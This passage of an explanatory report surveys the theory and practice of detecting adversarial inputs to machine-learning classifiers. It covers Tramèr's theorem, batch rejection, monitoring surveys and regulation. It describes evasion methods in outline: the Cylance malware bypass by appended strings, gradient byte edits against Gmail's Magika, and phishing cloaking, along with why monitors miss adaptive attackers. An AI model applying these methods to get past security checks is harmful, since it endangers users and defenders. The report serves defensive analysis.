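To see why this works, suppose the attacker started from $x$ and moved it by at most $\epsilon/2$. A label from step 1 is correct, because $\hat{x}$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$ and the detector never accepts such an input with a wrong label. The search in step 2 always finds something, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different input $x'$ first, but by the triangle inequality

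$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

So $x'$ is also within $\epsilon$ of $x$, and its label is correct too. In the same way, an error-correcting code that can detect four errors in a message can correct two.

Suppose a loan form has one field, income. People who earn 20,000 default and people who earn 100,000 repay. The detector refuses incomes below 30,000, approves those above 90,000 and flags everything in between. It is robust at a distance of 60,000, because someone who earns 20,000 and can change the figure by up to 60,000 can claim at most 80,000, which the detector flags.

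The new classifier should therefore withstand lies of up to 30,000. If the applicant who earns 20,000 claims 50,000, the detector flags the form and the classifier searches from 20,000 to 80,000. The only accepted incomes in that range are below 30,000, so it correctly refuses the loan. If the applicant claims 65,000, the classifier searches from 35,000 to 95,000. The only accepted incomes in that range are ones for which the detector approves the loan, so the classifier grants it, although the detector alone would have flagged the form.

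A detector still cannot catch a risky applicant whose profile is copied from a reliable one. If an attacker can change every field in which the two applicants differ, no detector can be robust for both, however much computing time it has.

### What the theorem leaves open

The search in step 2 may be infeasible for a neural network, because it requires solving an optimisation problem with no known efficient method. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a fast detector, even if no fast hardened classifier exists.

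The search is sometimes manageable for a loan form. If an applicant can change five fields, and both the model and the monitor change their output only at 30 cut-offs per field, there are $31^5$, or about 29 million, combinations to try. At 100,000 scores a second, trying them all takes about five minutes. A lender with a truly robust detector of this kind could build the hardened classifier and use it on flagged applications.

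Tramèr also proved a converse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector robust at $\epsilon$. The detector rejects any input that has a neighbour within $\epsilon/2$ that the classifier labels differently, which is an ideal version of a perturbation test. It also rejects every ordinary input that the classifier labels correctly but not robustly, which can cause many false alarms.

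RobustBench, a public leaderboard of hardened image models, lists a leading CIFAR-10 model that correctly classifies 93.68% of unaltered images, and 73.71% when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255. A detector built from this model would cover changes of up to 16/255, but it would reject at least 20% of unaltered images even though the model labels them correctly.

The model that scored 75.28% in Bunzel's comparison drops to 73.10% under an attack adapted to it. The best listed model from 2021 reached 66.56%. On CIFAR-100, the best result on RobustBench is 42.66%. A better model may exist outside the CIFAR-10 list, since Bunzel found in July 2026 that the list contained nothing published after 2024.

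### Checking published claims

The theorem is most useful for checking whether claims about detectors are plausible. If a paper reports a detector that is robust at some distance, readers can ask whether anyone has built a classifier that is equally robust at half that distance.

To make the comparison, Tramèr calculates robust accuracy by subtracting the false alarm rate, the share of attacks missed and the model's ordinary error rate from 100%. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector had a 5% error rate, missed at most 19% of attacks and raised false alarms on at most 20% of ordinary images. That gives a robust accuracy of at least 56% for changes with a Euclidean size of up to 4. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had a robust accuracy of 10% for changes half that size.

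Tramèr checked 14 published detectors in this way, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. The table shows four that were tested on CIFAR-10 with a limit on how much each pixel value could change.

| Detector | Claimed robust accuracy | Distance for the implied classifier | Best classifier in Tramèr's comparison | Best on RobustBench now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
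| NIC (2019) | 96% at 4/255 | 2/255 | 85% | At most 95.23% |
| Roth and colleagues' noise test (2019) | 66% at 8/255 | 4/255 | 79% | At least 73.71% |
| Mahalanobis distance (2018) | 81% at 20/255 | 10/255 | 59% | At most 73.71% |
| Generative classifiers (2019) | 80% at 26/255 | 13/255 | 44% | At most 73.71% |

The last column gives upper limits because RobustBench tests only changes of 8/255. A model can't be more accurate against larger changes than against smaller ones, and no hardened model on the list exceeds 95.23% accuracy even on unaltered images. Three of the four claims therefore still imply a classifier better than any listed today.

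Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks, and others had tried adaptive attacks that were probably weak. The detector with 56% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also tested on handwritten digits, against an adaptive attack that could change an image by a distance of up to 8.9. That is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could have replaced one digit with another. The paper nevertheless reported that the detector missed at most 5% of attacks.

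The check assumes that unlimited computing time for each prediction would not by itself make classifiers much more robust, which the theorem doesn't prove. Tramèr argues that hardened models seem to lack data, not computing power. Adversarially trained models can already classify every attacked image in CIFAR-10's training set correctly, but they do much worse on new images. The construction uses no extra training data, so it would be surprising if it did much better. Tramèr acknowledges that nobody knows for certain.

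Results for detectors with mathematical guarantees, which can't overstate robustness, fit the theorem closely. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% against changes of 4/255, and a separate detector had 37% against changes of 8/255. When the changes were twice as large, the figures were 33% and 32%. These detectors are fast enough to run, so detection had an advantage here, but only the factor of two that the theorem allows.

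Passing the check is weak evidence that a detector works. Roth and colleagues' noise test passed, but attackers later evaded it almost completely. The verifier that Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained to check a classifier's predictions also passes. Its misses, false alarms and ordinary errors on CIFAR-10 add up to about 70%, which leaves a believable robust accuracy of roughly 30% against changes of 8/255. The leading hardened model gets 73.71% of images right at the same budget without raising any alarms, though the comparison favours it somewhat because it is a much larger network trained with 300 million synthetic images.

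### Rejecting inputs from a batch

A defender who sees many inputs before deciding which to reject can get a different kind of guarantee. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) sets no limit on how far the attacker may change an input and assumes the attacker knows the model, its training data and the defender's algorithm.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, needs labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled new inputs:

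1. It trains a model $h$ on the labelled examples.
2. It looks for another model of the same type that agrees with $h$ on the training examples but disagrees with it on as many new inputs as possible.
3. It rejects the new inputs on which the two disagree.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no such model disagrees with $h$ on more than a small share of the batch.

This resembles a benchmark comparison in which the algorithm picks the benchmark models that disagree most with $h$ on the accepted inputs. It works because the correct rule is one of the candidates. The correct rule agrees with $h$ on the training data, so if $h$ were still wrong about many accepted inputs, the correct rule would disagree with $h$ on them and the algorithm couldn't stop. Rejectron also never rejects a training example, so it seldom rejects non-adversarial inputs from the same source as the training data.

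With $n$ training examples and $n$ new inputs, the share of the batch that Rejectron accepts and gets wrong is at most

$$b = \sqrt{\frac{2d\,\log_2 (2n)}{n}} + \frac{\log_2(1/\delta)}{n}$$

The share of honest inputs it rejects is also at most $b$, and both limits hold with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a type of model is by the largest number of points that models of that type can label in every possible way. For a linear rule with 28 fields, $d$ is 29.

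Suppose a lender had 200,000 labelled loans and waited a year to collect 200,000 new applications. With $\delta$ at 5%, $b$ would be 7.3%, which allows about 14,700 wrong decisions. If the batch contained only 40 attacks, Rejectron could miss all of them without violating the guarantee. Lowering $b$ to about 1.2% would take ten million labelled loans and ten million applications. The formula describes the worst case, and Rejectron may do better in practice. However, Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that every algorithm needs large numbers of both training examples and new inputs.

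The method is better suited to attacks that come in large numbers. In an experiment with handwritten letters, an attacker found letters that the model misclassified and repeated them many times. A simple, label-free variant of Rejectron rejected mostly these repeats and kept its accuracy high on the rest.

### Detection and mitigation

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares two defences for a model that the attacker can inspect. In defence by detection, the defender raises an alarm whenever the model gets too many inputs in a batch wrong. In defence by mitigation, the defender may also replace the model's answers with better ones.

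They prove that for classification, a detector exists exactly when a mitigation does. A detector counts as a mitigation because the defender can return the model's own answers and raise an alarm when they are unreliable. The defender can turn a mitigation into a detector by comparing the mitigation's answers with the model's and raising an alarm if they differ too often.

This is Hall's benchmark comparison with a proof. Let $\epsilon$ now stand for a tolerated error rate. On honest batches, the model and the mitigation are each wrong on at most $2\epsilon$ of inputs, so they differ on at most $4\epsilon$. If an attack makes the model wrong on more than $7\epsilon$ of a batch but the two still differ on no more than $4\epsilon$, the mitigation must be wrong on more than $3\epsilon$. The mitigation's guarantee makes that unlikely unless it raises an alarm.

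Unlike Tramèr's construction, this one is fast and needs no limit on the size of the change to the input. But its guarantee is weaker, because a mitigation may still raise an alarm instead of answering, whereas Tramèr's classifier must label every input correctly. Neither result shows that detecting attacks is as easy as people hope.

The equivalence fails for models that generate text or other open-ended outputs, because two good answers can differ. Gluch and Goldwasser used cryptography to build an artificial task in which no efficient detector can tell difficult inputs from ordinary ones. The defender can still resist an attack by learning from a few additional examples after it arrives and then answering the difficult inputs correctly.

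### What a bank or a malware scanner could satisfy

Tramèr's theorem suits a bank reasonably well, because the number of changed fields is a proper distance. It suits a malware scanner less well if the attacker can add code but can't remove the harmful part. The proof assumes that changes can be reversed, because its classifier searches backwards from the altered file.

The guarantee of Goldwasser and colleagues fits the scanner better. It requires the right answer to depend only on the submitted input and to stay the same between training and use. Whether a program steals passwords depends largely on the program itself. The scanner could also recheck each day's files as a batch, although a file may do harm before then. But the VC dimension of a large neural network or several hundred boosted trees is probably too high for the guarantee to mean much.

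A bank can't be sure from a loan form whether the applicant will repay. If someone who earns 24,000 claims to earn 60,000, a rule that is correct for honest forms approves the loan, and that approval counts as correct under the guarantee. Honest borrowers also default for reasons that no form records. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if even the best rule has an error rate of $\eta$, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below some constant multiple of $\sqrt{\eta}$. If $\eta$ is 4%, $\sqrt{\eta}$ is 20%.

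Gluch and Goldwasser assume that whoever trains the model is honest, which excludes an insider who plants a trigger. They also let the defender keep some information secret and use new data that was not used to train the model. A bank or an antivirus company could do both, for example by training a private benchmark model on recent cases. But Gluch and Goldwasser's proof starts from a mitigation that already answers attacked inputs correctly or raises an alarm, and a private benchmark model that receives the same false income figure as the main model will probably do neither.

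## Attacks and monitoring in deployed systems

The attackers in most of the experiments so far were researchers with a copy of the model and plenty of time. Criminals want money or access and will usually take the easiest route. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that real attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that security teams have therefore given defences against adversarial examples a low priority.

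Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from an adversarial example or from an attack that used gradients. This is limited evidence, because victims often can't tell how an attacker made an input. So the researchers also asked a security company for data on pages that were hard for its phishing detector to classify.

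### Phishing pages that a commercial detector missed

A phishing website imitates a well-known brand to steal passwords or card numbers. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, describe how one commercial detector works. It compares each page with stored pages from the brands it protects, and passes exact matches as genuine. For any other page, it calculates how confident it is that the page imitates one of those brands:

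- If the confidence is high, it blocks the page.
- If the confidence is low, it treats the page as harmless.
- If the confidence is in between, it lets the page through and puts it in a queue for analysts.

The review queue acts as a monitor because it flags pages that the model classifies with low confidence. In July 2022, the detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied classified roughly 9,000 phishing pages with low confidence. Checking them at one minute each would take an analyst 150 hours, about a month of full-time work, and any legitimate pages in the queue would add to that.

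The vast majority of the 9,000 pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the others, the attackers had used tricks security teams have known for decades. An anomaly detector would probably have flagged most of the unfamiliar pages, but also many new, legitimate websites.

The queue did catch these pages, but too late for anyone who had already visited them. Draganovic and colleagues showed some pages from such a queue to 126 people without mentioning phishing. Most people spotted the crude imitations, but a few well-made pages deceived almost everyone, including IT experts. An analyst with limited time should probably start with the convincing pages.

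The 9,000 pages leave out the most successful evasions, because an attacker who optimised a page against the detector would try to push its confidence down to "low", and the page would then never enter the queue. On their poster, Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients and that nobody can yet prove it. In the data, crude pages often get past the detector's automatic block, so most phishing gangs have little reason to try anything harder.

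*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS (2026)* makes the same point about network intrusion detection systems, but it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues, so it isn't new evidence.

### Why simple attacks are often enough

Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector they could only query. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure the effort of an attack in queries, but for these teams the time spent was probably the larger burden.

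A store of past queries might well have revealed hundreds of attempts on a small set of pages. Facebook's spam filter already works partly this way. It has four layers, and the first ones are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The filter also delays its response, so a spammer may not know which message caused a block or whether a model was involved.

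Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a defence can be worth having even if it works only against attackers with limited knowledge, because those attackers are more common. This is probably the best argument for the monitors Hall proposed. Most of them fail against an attacker who designs inputs to evade them, but a lender may rarely face such an attacker.

That argument depends on the cost of expertise, which has fallen since 2022. The *AutoAdvExBench* results showed that coding agents can now do some of the work of reading a defence and writing an attack on it. Attackers can also afford to put far more effort into one large fraudulent loan than into one phishing page.

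### Appending harmless text to malware

The best-known evasion of a commercial malware scanner targeted Cylance's antivirus product, which used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or harmless. In 2019, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber analysed the product and found that its model was strongly biased towards one particular game. They appended a list of text strings to a malicious file, which changed its score enough to avoid detection without using gradients or altering the malicious code.

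Reports differ on how often the Cylance bypass worked. Skylight's own account in the AI Incident Database gives a success rate of 100% for the ten most common malware programs of May 2019 and close to 90% for a larger sample of 384. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the reported rate as about 85% but adds that Cylance's internal tests found 50%. Even 50% is high for a method that an unskilled attacker could apply to any file.

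AVID's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, classifies the bypass as an adversarial example. That classification fits the definition used here, but security researchers found the bypass, and the evidence doesn't show that criminals used it.

Several of the monitors could have caught it:

- A second scanner that looked for known malicious code would probably have disagreed with the neural network, because the samples included familiar malware such as Zeus. An attacker who also disguised the code could have fooled both.
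- A sensitivity sweep that appended common strings to malicious files might have revealed the bias before Cylance released the model.
- A count of repeated content could have flagged unrelated programs that all ended with the same strings.

A monotonic model, whose score can't fall when someone adds material to a file, would have prevented the attack without an alarm.

Cylance released a fix within three days. It added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop attacks using these strings and make similar attacks harder to find. But it judged that attackers could almost certainly still exploit the remaining features, and advised companies to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

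### An authorised attack on Gmail

Gradients can be the easier method of attack when the attacker has a copy of the model. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, tested this on Gmail with Google's permission. Gmail first checks an attachment for signs of known malware. Magika, a neural network, then helps identify the file's type, and Gmail sends the file to a specialised scanner for that type. If Magika mistakes a PDF for something else, the PDF scanner may not examine it.

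Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. Google had published the model, so the researchers could practise on an exact copy. They used gradients to find the bytes that most affected the model's output. To keep files working, they then changed only places such as comments, which don't affect what the file does.

| What the attacker has | Bytes changed | Success against Magika |
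|---|---|---|
| An exact copy, with no need to keep the file working | 5 | 90% |
| An exact copy, but the file must still work | 13 | 90% |
| One model trained separately in the same way | 10 | 35% |
| Extensive resources, but no copy of the newly defended model | 50 | 20% |

These success rates measure how often the attack fooled Magika, not how often malware got through Gmail. To demonstrate the whole attack, Nasr and colleagues sent an altered malicious PDF to a second account of their own, and Gmail delivered it.

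Besides fooling Magika, they altered the PDF to get past conventional tools that identify files by simple rules, and removed the ".pdf" ending because it would have sent the file to the PDF scanner. Comparing Magika's output with that of a rule-based tool would probably have caught a file altered only to fool Magika, but could easily have missed this one.

Comparing Magika's results with those of an older rule-based system would also raise false alarms. Google reports that Magika allowed 11% more files to reach specialised scanners than its older rule-based systems did, so the old and new methods must disagree about many harmless files.

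The missing file extension is a more promising clue. Gmail could hold back attachments without one, or send them to several scanners. This rule would inconvenience some honest senders, but it takes little compute and doesn't depend on how well a model resists attack. Storing queries would have been less useful, since the researchers did most of their work on their own copy.

Nasr and colleagues first tried standard remedies such as randomisation, but none significantly reduced the attack's success rate. They then developed their own defence, which Google has since deployed. It depends on the production model staying secret, unlike the published version. Their aim was to make Magika no longer the weakest part of the system, a more realistic goal than stopping every attack.

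### Attacks that hide the real input

Help Net Security's *PhishLumos* (2026) reports that phishing campaigns increasingly use cloaking, in which a website shows the malicious page to real visitors but blocks automated scanners or shows them harmless content. A page could also delay loading a brand's logo until a detector has taken its screenshot.

None of the monitors that score an input can catch cloaking, because the site sends the scanner a harmless page. Adding a second model wouldn't help, since it would see the same page. The defender needs a second view of the site, for example from an ordinary home connection, to compare with the first. A lender does much the same when it checks a reported income against payroll records.

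Someone can also try to pass an identity check with another person's picture, as in the attempts against ID.me. An anomaly detector is unlikely to flag a picture of a real face, just as it is unlikely to flag a copied loan profile. Comparing each picture with past submissions could reveal one face used under several names. That comparison would miss a picture used only once, so the service also needs evidence that the person shown is in front of the camera.

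There is much less public evidence about attacks on fraud and credit models. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning (2021)*, based on interviews with practitioners, found evidence of semi-automated fraud against machine-learning systems. Detailed accounts from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. Banks have little reason to publish them, so the lack of accounts doesn't show that such attacks are rare.

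### What organisations monitor

*Adversarial Machine Learning (2020)* reported that most of the 28 organisations interviewed were not equipped to detect or respond to attacks on their models. *Machine Learning Security in Industry (2022)* concluded from a survey that security incidents involving machine learning were less common than ordinary ones, but that monitoring for them might still be worthwhile.

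More recent work suggests that organisations monitor mainly for faults. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 people who work with machine learning, and 77% said they monitored their live systems. They mostly tracked accuracy, response time, use of computing resources and drift (changes in the data over time). Those who monitored security used methods such as anomaly detection, and responded with measures such as input filters and query limits. The summary of these methods doesn't include comparing predictions with a second model's.

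The survey offers little evidence about banks, because its participants came mostly from Pakistan, Australia and the United States, and many worked in education or engineering. But two of its findings would matter to any lender. Participants complained of alert fatigue from false alarms, which tend to outnumber real ones when attacks are rare. Only 16% said their teams usually found and fixed a problem in less than a day, while 44% needed one or two days and most of the rest needed longer. A fraudster who found an application that worked could submit many copies in that time.

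*Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems (2025)* reports that some practitioners warned that telling users an input looks adversarial would help attackers work out the defence. They recommended showing a generic error message and recording the real reason internally.

The evidence that live monitoring works is limited even for ordinary faults. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 sources, including 39 websites for monitoring tools. Of the 78 sources that presented a tool or method:

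- 45 reported no formal evaluation.
- 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions.
- Nine evaluated monitoring in a live system.

The review sorts methods for detecting problems into nine types, from statistical tests to trained classifiers. None of the nine compares two models' predictions for the same input. The closest type uses a language model to judge another model's output, which suits generated text better than loan decisions.

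Nobody seems to have published a detection rate or false alarm rate for a benchmark model used against attackers in a live system. A bank may have measured these privately, but the public case for Hall's comparison still rests on laboratory tests with images, experiments on how attacks transfer, and the general practice of benchmarking in model validation.

### What official texts ask for

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a monitor. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their security must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack, and the article explicitly names adversarial examples as one of them.

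The Act classes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, so the article would cover the lender's model. The high-risk category excludes systems that detect financial fraud and biometric systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be. A bank's fraud detector or an identity check may therefore be exempt from this duty, although both face determined attackers.

The Act originally applied these rules to credit scoring from 2 August 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postpone that to 2 December 2027. Article 15 sets no detection rate or false alarm rate. Its phrase "where appropriate" also leaves room to argue that a hardened model or a payroll check is a better use of money than a monitor.

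NIST's 2025 report on adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, rates detecting adversarial examples as about as hard as making a model robust to them. The report is a guide to attacks and defences, not a set of rules, so a lender can't show that a monitor is adequate just by citing the report.

ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists adversarial input detection as a countermeasure. It recommends blocking inputs or queries that differ from known harmless behaviour or resemble past attacks. But copied profiles look harmless, and an adaptive attacker can avoid resembling past attacks. ATLAS also recommends ensembles, which combine several models. The Cylance product already used an ensemble, according to the CERT Coordination Center, and appended text still fooled it.

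In November 2026, the US OCC issued a framework to help its examiners assess how banks use "Super Intelligence". The term comes from a September 2026 executive order and covers what US government documents previously called artificial intelligence. The framework covers uses such as credit decisions and fraud detection, but a footnote says it applies more to generative and agentic systems. For conventional models such as boosted trees, it refers examiners to the OCC's version of SR 26-2.

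Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the framework creates no enforceable standards for banks. Its section on cybersecurity covers the integrity of data and models, monitoring and incident response. Its section on performance suggests that monitoring may need to address both average results and rare events that could cause material harm. This applies to the lender, where 40 successful attacks among 200,000 applications would hardly affect average accuracy.

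The framework leaves each bank to choose metrics and thresholds that match the possible consequences. More guidance may follow, because the OCC (2026) and the other regulators plan to ask for information on how banks manage the risks of their models, including those that use AI.
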